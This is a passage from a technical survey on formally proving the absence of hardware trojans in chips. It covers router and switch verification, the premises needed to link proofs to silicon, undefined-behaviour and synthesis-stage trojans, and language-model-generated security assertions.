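Wassel and colleagues write that they proved noninterference down to the gates, but their final check covered only one switch allocator with two domains. They generated its tracking logic and simulated it on chosen inputs, with the labels in both directions. These simulations support the design but do not prove noninterference, and the paper's argument for the rest of the router is informal.

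### On-chip routers with complete proofs

Later projects did obtain complete proofs, but of correct delivery rather than secrecy. In *A Beneš Based NoC Switching Architecture for Mixed Criticality Embedded Systems*, Kerrison, May and Eder (2016) built a network from many small identical switches. They used the model checker JasperGold to verify that two inputs never share an output and that every route leads to the expected destination. The time to verify a single switch grew exponentially with its number of ports. Checking the destinations took about 90 minutes on a network with only eight ports and one data wire per port. They suggest proving the small switches separately and then checking the fixed wiring between them.

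Kurze and colleagues avoid the growth by using one Rocq proof for every network their tool, NoC-Out, can generate, whatever its size or number of dimensions. The proof shows that the hardware follows a formal specification, never deadlocks and eventually delivers every message, provided the connected cores accept messages immediately. It works by induction over distance and dimensions, so a larger network needs no new proof.

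Each channel between routers holds only one message, so there is no large shared buffer. To make the circuits fast, the team had to switch off safety logic that the compiler normally adds, and the compiler's correctness proof doesn't cover that setting. The method applies only to networks that NoC-Out generates, so it can't check a router that a vendor wrote in Verilog. A vendor could use it to sell a router with a proof that would rule out trojans that misroute or lose messages, but the routers still let one core's traffic delay another's.

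### Proofs about forwarding rules and switch software

Much of the work published as "network verification" checks whether the tables and programs in a network send packets where the operator intends, rather than proving properties of the hardware. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013), a survey, lists hardware proofs separately and gives only a few examples, including Fairisle.

*Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) comes closest to a commercial chip. It aims to prove that a program and its configuration are correct on Tofino, a programmable switch chip. The researchers built a formal model of the switch from the manufacturer's documentation, so the proof assumes that the chip behaves as documented. It therefore cannot rule out a trojan, which by definition makes the chip depart from its documentation.

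Gate counts in this field can also mislead. *Model Checking Data Flows in Concurrent Network Updates (Full Version)* (2019) describes proofs with the hardware model checker ABC on circuits of up to 27,619 gates. Those circuits encode a network and a planned change to its forwarding rules, so their gate counts don't measure the size of any switch's hardware.

There appears to be no published security proof for a full commercial switch chip or for the RTL of a complete Ethernet switch, although manufacturers may have unpublished ones. The largest switch put into service with a detailed public account of its hardware proof seems to be Fairisle's fabric, which has four inputs and four outputs. NoC-Out's theorem applies to networks of any size, and Darbari and Singleton's packet queue holds 1,024 packets, but neither design is a complete switch with a parser, tables, a shared buffer and a scheduler.

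## From a checked proof to a chip without trojans

A buyer who has a valid proof about a design still needs five premises to conclude that the finished chip contains no trojan:

1. The properties cover every unauthorised behaviour.
2. The assumptions about the inputs and the reset are true, and the proof doesn't succeed merely because it checks nothing.
3. The proof tool and its model of Verilog are correct.
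4. The final netlist behaves like the RTL in the proof.
5. The silicon behaves like the netlist.

If one of these is false, the theorem can still be true of the design while the chip contains a trojan.

### Do the properties cover every unauthorised behaviour?

In *HardFails*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019) tested how many security bugs experts can express as properties when they already know the bugs. They used 31 bugs in PULPissimo, an open-source system-on-chip with a RISC-V processor. Ten were already in the design. The researchers and engineers from Intel had planted the other 21, most of them modelled on published vulnerabilities.

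In a contest, 54 teams searched for the bugs, mainly by reading the code and simulating it. One team tried VeriCoq, the Verilog-to-Coq converter, but had little success because it didn't scale to the complete chip and required expertise. The researchers then tried two formal tools from Cadence, one that checks written properties and one that searches for forbidden information flows.

| Outcome | Bugs (of 31) |
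|---|---|
| Researchers could write a property | 17 |
| Property checker found the bug | 15 |
| Flow checker found the bug | 6, all among those 15 |
| Only reading or simulation found it | 11 |
| No method found it | 5 |

Four of the 11 bugs are on the list only because contestants had found them. Even so, the formal tools missed about half the bugs under the best possible conditions. Knowing each bug in advance removed the risk of writing the wrong property, as Dessouky and colleagues point out, but a buyer looking for a trojan doesn't have that knowledge.

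The property checker did well on bugs that violate a simple rule. In one such bug, the debug unit compared only 31 of the 32 bits of a password. The five bugs that no method found include an insecure hash function, a cryptography module that didn't work and an AES key in unprotected memory.

Dessouky and colleagues give four reasons for such failures. Some bugs involve many modules, and when the team loaded the whole chip, the tool ran out of memory and crashed. The commercial tools also didn't model how long an operation takes or what the caches hold. Finally, some bugs depend on firmware. The RTL alone doesn't show whether the memory holding the AES key is protected, because firmware sets up the protection.

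The timing gap is a limitation of those tools, not of formal methods in general. In Ariane, another RISC-V processor, the team noticed that two kinds of page fault take different numbers of cycles, and a program can use the difference to learn which memory addresses are in use. A two-copy check can express this leak because it compares the outputs in every cycle, but the team counted at least seven modules that such a proof would have to include. The firmware gap is harder to close because no property of the RTL can establish what the firmware will do.

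Nobody hid these bugs on purpose, but a trojan's author can choose the behaviour that a buyer is least likely to write a property for.

A complete specification would answer the objection, but Hallman, Landoll and colleagues note in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* that complete and trusted models of purchased cores are generally unavailable, except for certain critical blocks.

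### Behaviour that the specification leaves open

Most specifications are incomplete even when they are correct. Suppose the toy block's datasheet defines `out` only while `ready` is 1:

```
assign out = ready ? (data ^ key) : 8'h00;   // clean
assign out = ready ? (data ^ key) : key;     // with a trojan
```

Both versions satisfy the property "whenever `ready` is 1, `out` equals `data` XOR `key`", but the second reveals the key whenever the block is idle. It has no trigger, so a screening method that looks for triggers can't find it. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, explain that such a trojan doesn't need a trigger because it never violates the specification.

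Real designs have many gaps of this kind, such as the data lines of an idle bus or the unused bits of a register. Fern and colleagues consider fully specifying a design often impossible and otherwise expensive. *Hiding Hardware Trojan Communication Channels in Partially Specified SoC Bus Functionality* presents a model for building a covert channel on any on-chip bus, whatever its protocol, by altering signals only in cycles when nobody checks them.

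The buyer can look for these trojans without deciding what the undefined behaviour should be. Let x be a signal, C a condition under which the specification doesn't define x, and f the function that computes the design's outputs and next register values. A solver then looks for a solution to:

```
C  and  ( f(x = x0) != f(x = x1) )
```

A solution is a pair of values of x that give different results when x shouldn't matter. Fern and colleagues tried this on a small adder with a bus interface, in which a trojan sent four bits of data over the idle bus and stored them in unused register bits. The check flagged the two bus signals the trojan used and flagged nothing in the clean design. It took less than a second on the 839-gate adder and about nine seconds on a serial port with 5,829 gates.

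An engineer has to list the pairs of x and C and can easily overlook some. *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* (Fern and Cheng, 2019) derives the list from a design's existing assertions. A program searches simulation records for every situation in which no assertion checks a given signal, and a solver then tests whether the signal could do harm there. An output counts as harmless if it is constant or keeps its previous value. When `ready` is 0, this is true of the clean toy block but not of the one with the trojan.

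Arm provides 48 assertions for AXI4-Lite, a widely used bus protocol. A design with a trojan violated none of them in simulation. Given these assertions and the clean design, the program found 31 unchecked situations in about five seconds, classed 27 as harmless and flagged four. Two were false alarms, and the other two showed that register contents could appear on the bus during a reset, which a trojan could exploit. On the design with the trojan, the program also flagged the signals involved, and the solver's solution included the value that activates the trojan. However, the program's list of unchecked situations comes from simulation, so it can omit situations that the tests never reach.

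Noninterference applies in every cycle, including those for which the datasheet leaves behaviour undefined. Undefined behaviour is therefore most dangerous on ports like `out`, which the engineer has exempted from noninterference because they legitimately depend on the key.

### Automatic property generation

Language models can write more properties than an engineer has time to write. *CHARGE* (Tan and Sturton, 2026) uses the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of typical flaws, in place of the missing security specification. For each flaw, a language model reads the RTL and identifies the signals that need protection. It then describes how those signals should behave and writes assertions, which a model checker tests.

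CHARGE found 27 of 42 known bugs in designs from three yearly contests: 13 of 18 in the 2018 chip, which is the one from *HardFails*, 3 of 10 in the 2019 chip and 11 of 14 in the 2021 chip. When Tan and Sturton simply asked GPT-4.1, the model CHARGE uses, for assertions about the 2021 chip, it found one bug. CHARGE also found a previously unknown flaw, an AES key that survives a reset, and corrected three human-written properties.

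In one respect, these figures make the method look better than it is, because Tan and Sturton left out six bugs. The existing handwritten properties had failed to catch four of these, and for another, Tan and Sturton could write only a property tailored to that bug. On the other hand, both formal tools in *HardFails* had missed three of the bugs that CHARGE found on the 2018 chip. The modules containing bugs that CHARGE missed averaged 872 lines, compared with 355 for the modules containing bugs it found.

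Three of the failures are the most worrying for trojan detection because the faulty code seems to have misled the model. In one, the designers had left out a state transition, and the model treated the transition as forbidden. A model that infers intended behaviour from a dishonest vendor's code may likewise write a property that permits the trojan. CHARGE also excludes information flow and side channels, so it doesn't write properties such as "the key never reaches this pin".

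*Assertain* (Tarek, Saha and colleagues, 2026) combines the same catalogue with a threat model. On 11 designs, the tool outperformed GPT-5 by 61 percent in generating correct assertions. This comparison doesn't show how many weaknesses both missed.

A better answer to the objection is to use a method that needs no list of properties, such as the two-copy trojan check. That check works only on non-interfering accelerators, and only for trojans whose triggers use stored state.

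### True assumptions and vacuous proofs

Nearly every proof assumes something about the inputs, such as that a reset occurs only once, at the start, or that a neighbouring block never sends two requests at once. The theorem doesn't cover a run that breaks the assumption, and an attacker who controls those inputs can break it deliberately. Assumptions about signals inside the chip need their own proofs, as the case of Intel's controller showed. An attacker may control the inputs on the chip's outer pins, so the proof should allow those inputs to take any value.

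An assumption can also empty a proof of content. Suppose the toy block has a `start` input, and an engineer wants to show that the ready pins of two copies agree in the cycle after each start:

```
assume property (@(posedge clk) start == 0);    // left over from another test
assert property (@(posedge clk) start |=> ready1 == ready2);
```

Because of the forgotten assumption, `start` is never 1, so the assertion never compares the pins. Version A of the running example passes, as would any other design. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. Contradictory assumptions are worse because no run satisfies them all, so the tool will prove every property, including "0 equals 1".

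A model checker can detect the first problem if the engineer asks it for a run in which `start` is 1. Tan and Sturton generate such a request with every assertion. On the 2021 chip, 7.8 percent of the GPT-4.1 assertions had a condition that could never occur. The engineer can detect contradictory assumptions by asking the tool to prove something false and checking that the proof fails. *LASA* (2025), another method for generating security properties, instead has a language model judge each property using nine rules about vacuity. This may improve the properties, but it does not replace finding an actual run.

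Proof assistants need a similar check to catch theorems like `no_leak_2`, whose condition can never hold. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one for AI-written mathematics, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless statement and reruns the proof. A genuine proof should now fail. If it still succeeds, the theorem's conditions probably contradict each other. The researchers added this check after a theorem about the zeros of a special function passed a faithfulness review even though its conditions could not all hold. A buyer of proof-carrying hardware could run the same test on the vendor's theorems.

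A property can also be too weak without being vacuous. To find weak properties, an engineer can plant faults in the design and see whether the proof still succeeds. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, do this with 20 altered copies of the design per round and calculate:

```
detection rate = altered designs detected / (all altered designs - invalid ones)
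```

If the assertions detect fewer than 85 percent of the faults, a language model receives the undetected ones and strengthens the assertions. The detection rate reached 90 to 100 percent for six of the seven designs. For the seventh, a memory controller, it stayed at 36.8 percent after four rounds, because some faults changed internal timing without any visible effect within the cycles the tool examined.

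The memory controller's result is a reason for caution in trojan checks, because a delayed trigger also has no visible effect. Small random faults also don't resemble a trojan, which usually adds a circuit and leaves the rest of the design unchanged. A buyer can test a trojan proof more directly by inserting something like version A and confirming that the proof fails.

### The proof tool and its model of Verilog

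A model checker is a large program, and an error in it could produce a false "proved". *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) notes that if a tool reports only a verdict, its users have to trust the tool itself. The remedy is for the tool to also produce a certificate that a much smaller program can check.

For a property that must hold in every cycle, the certificate can be an invariant. For the trojan-free 0-to-9 counter, it would be `count <= 9`. The checker would repeat the short induction queries with a SAT solver, which can record its steps for another small program to check. If the property is false, the certificate is a run that violates it, which anyone can replay in a simulator.

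Tools that enter the international hardware model-checking competition must supply such certificates, and the organisers validate them. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) reports a certificate format that adds very little to the running time on the competition's problems. Most of the trojan experiments described earlier relied on the results of commercial tools instead. A buyer who can't get a certificate from such a tool can at least repeat the proof with a tool from another company.

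A certificate applies to the circuit that the tool built from the Verilog code, so the translation from code to circuit could still contain an error. Checking that translation requires an exact mathematical definition of Verilog. *A Proof-Producing Translator for Verilog Development in HOL*, by Lööw and Myreen, provides one for a subset of the language. Their translator takes a circuit written as a function in the proof assistant HOL, produces Verilog and automatically proves that the two correspond. A vendor could develop a core this way, but the translator doesn't help a buyer who receives handwritten Verilog, because it only translates from HOL to Verilog.

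### From the RTL to the final netlist

After the proof and before manufacturing, a synthesis tool turns the RTL into gates, and engineers insert test circuits and often make late corrections directly in the netlist. Any of these steps can add a trojan or activate a dormant one, as Krieg's AES-T800 example showed. Braibant and Chlipala (2013) argue in *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* that verifying source code is useless if the compiler then introduces errors.

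Synthesis can add behaviour that the RTL doesn't specify. A controller with three states needs two flip-flops, which can hold four values. If the RTL leaves the fourth value undefined, the synthesis tool determines the controller's behaviour in that state. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) describes a search for trojans triggered by undefined transitions. The first two stages of the search examine the netlist, because a search of the RTL alone would miss the transitions that synthesis adds.

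Engineers usually extend a proof about the RTL to the netlist with an equivalence check between the two. The check should use the last netlist before layout, since an earlier comparison doesn't cover later edits. Engineers normally run it with the test mode off, so it doesn't rule out a scan chain leaking a secret when the test mode is on. The buyer therefore has to repeat the information-flow proof on the final netlist with the test mode allowed, or prove that the chip erases its secrets before entering that mode.

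Many buyers can see neither the RTL nor the netlist. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) describes a cryptographic protocol that lets a vendor prove to them that a core matches a public specification without revealing the core. The buyer still needs a way to confirm that the delivered core is the one the proof covers.

Equivalence checking can also miss trojans. In *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built trojans that leave the design logically equivalent to the clean one, so the check correctly passes. Some of these trojans leak a secret only when an attacker forces the chip to run outside its normal timing, which a logical model doesn't represent. The coarse taint rule is a partial defence because it reports even the paths from the key that the logic always blocks. But if an output is supposed to depend on the key, the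 buyer can't use such a report to tell whether a trojan is present.

Verified synthesis avoids the comparison by proving the synthesis tool correct. *Lutsig* (Lööw, 2021) is a Verilog compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4. If an engineer has proved a property of the Verilog code, Lutsig transfers the theorem to a netlist made of the target chip's components. It currently produces netlists for a class of FPGAs and accepts only a small part of Verilog.

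*Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development* (Lööw, 2022) works out how to fit Verilog features that make sense only as descriptions of hardware into verified-circuit development. Companies making AI accelerators or switch chips still depend on commercial synthesis tools, so equivalence checking remains the practical choice.

### From the netlist to the silicon

The gates in a netlist are standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library, each with a declared function. A proof about the netlist assumes that every cell performs its declared function. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) points out that existing assessment techniques don't model trojans hidden inside the cells. If a cell does something other than its declared function, a correct proof about the netlist may not hold for the manufactured chip.

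The foundry can also depart from the layout. In 2013, researchers described trojans that leave the wiring unchanged and alter only the silicon's doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. In 2016, others described a trojan that relies on analog effects, which a model of zeros and ones doesn't represent. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) also distinguishes parametric trojans, which make a chip less reliable by weakening its wires or transistors. Proving properties of the RTL can't rule out any of these trojans.

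Physical inspection is the main way to check for changes made during manufacturing. A laboratory grinds or etches a sample chip, photographs it with an electron microscope and compares the images with the layout. This destroys the sample, so it provides evidence about the other chips only if the foundry made them all alike.

Some substitutions don't show in the images. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied published images of four chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every cell library they found cells that compute different functions but look identical or nearly identical from the back of the chip, and the 28-nanometre library had the most. They also showed that an attacker could use such cells to give ordinary software on a small RISC-V processor privileges it shouldn't have.

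Their threat model starts where an RTL proof ends, with the assumption that the finished design has no trojans and that an attacker can then swap cells. They recommend that designers identify the look-alike cells in advance and avoid them in security-critical chips, which they expect to have little effect on area or speed. Imaging that reveals doping could distinguish some of the pairs, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive. These results apply only to attackers who swap cells from the same library. Dorschel and colleagues write that no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom.

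### Which trojans each method can rule out

The methods in the table can prove a trojan's absence only if the proof covers every cycle and the other premises hold.

| Trojan | Method that can prove its absence | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a secret through a pin that shouldn't depend on it | Flow tracking with a model checker, or two copies with different secrets | Correct labels for every secret and pin |
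| Leaks a secret through an output that may depend on it | Comparison with a specification | A complete specification of that output |
| Gives wrong results or stops responding | Comparison with a specification, including a time limit for each response | The specification and the limit |
| Does any of these after a trigger based on stored state, in a non-interfering accelerator | Two copies with different histories | A careful review of false alarms and of registers outside the layers |
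| Corrupts an important register | Proof that the register changes only in permitted ways | The full list of permitted changes |
| Uses behaviour that the specification leaves open | Solver check of each undefined situation | A complete list of those situations |
| Leaks through power or radio | None in general; the two-copy check excludes payload registers that depend on earlier jobs | Physical measurements as well |
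| Acts only outside the chip's normal timing | Coarse flow tracking, for pins with no permitted path from the secret | Control of the clock for all other outputs |
| Enters during synthesis or later netlist edits | Equivalence checking or verified synthesis | The final netlist and a separate proof for test mode |
| Sits inside a standard cell, or enters at the foundry | None based on the RTL or netlist | A trusted library and foundry, or physical inspection |
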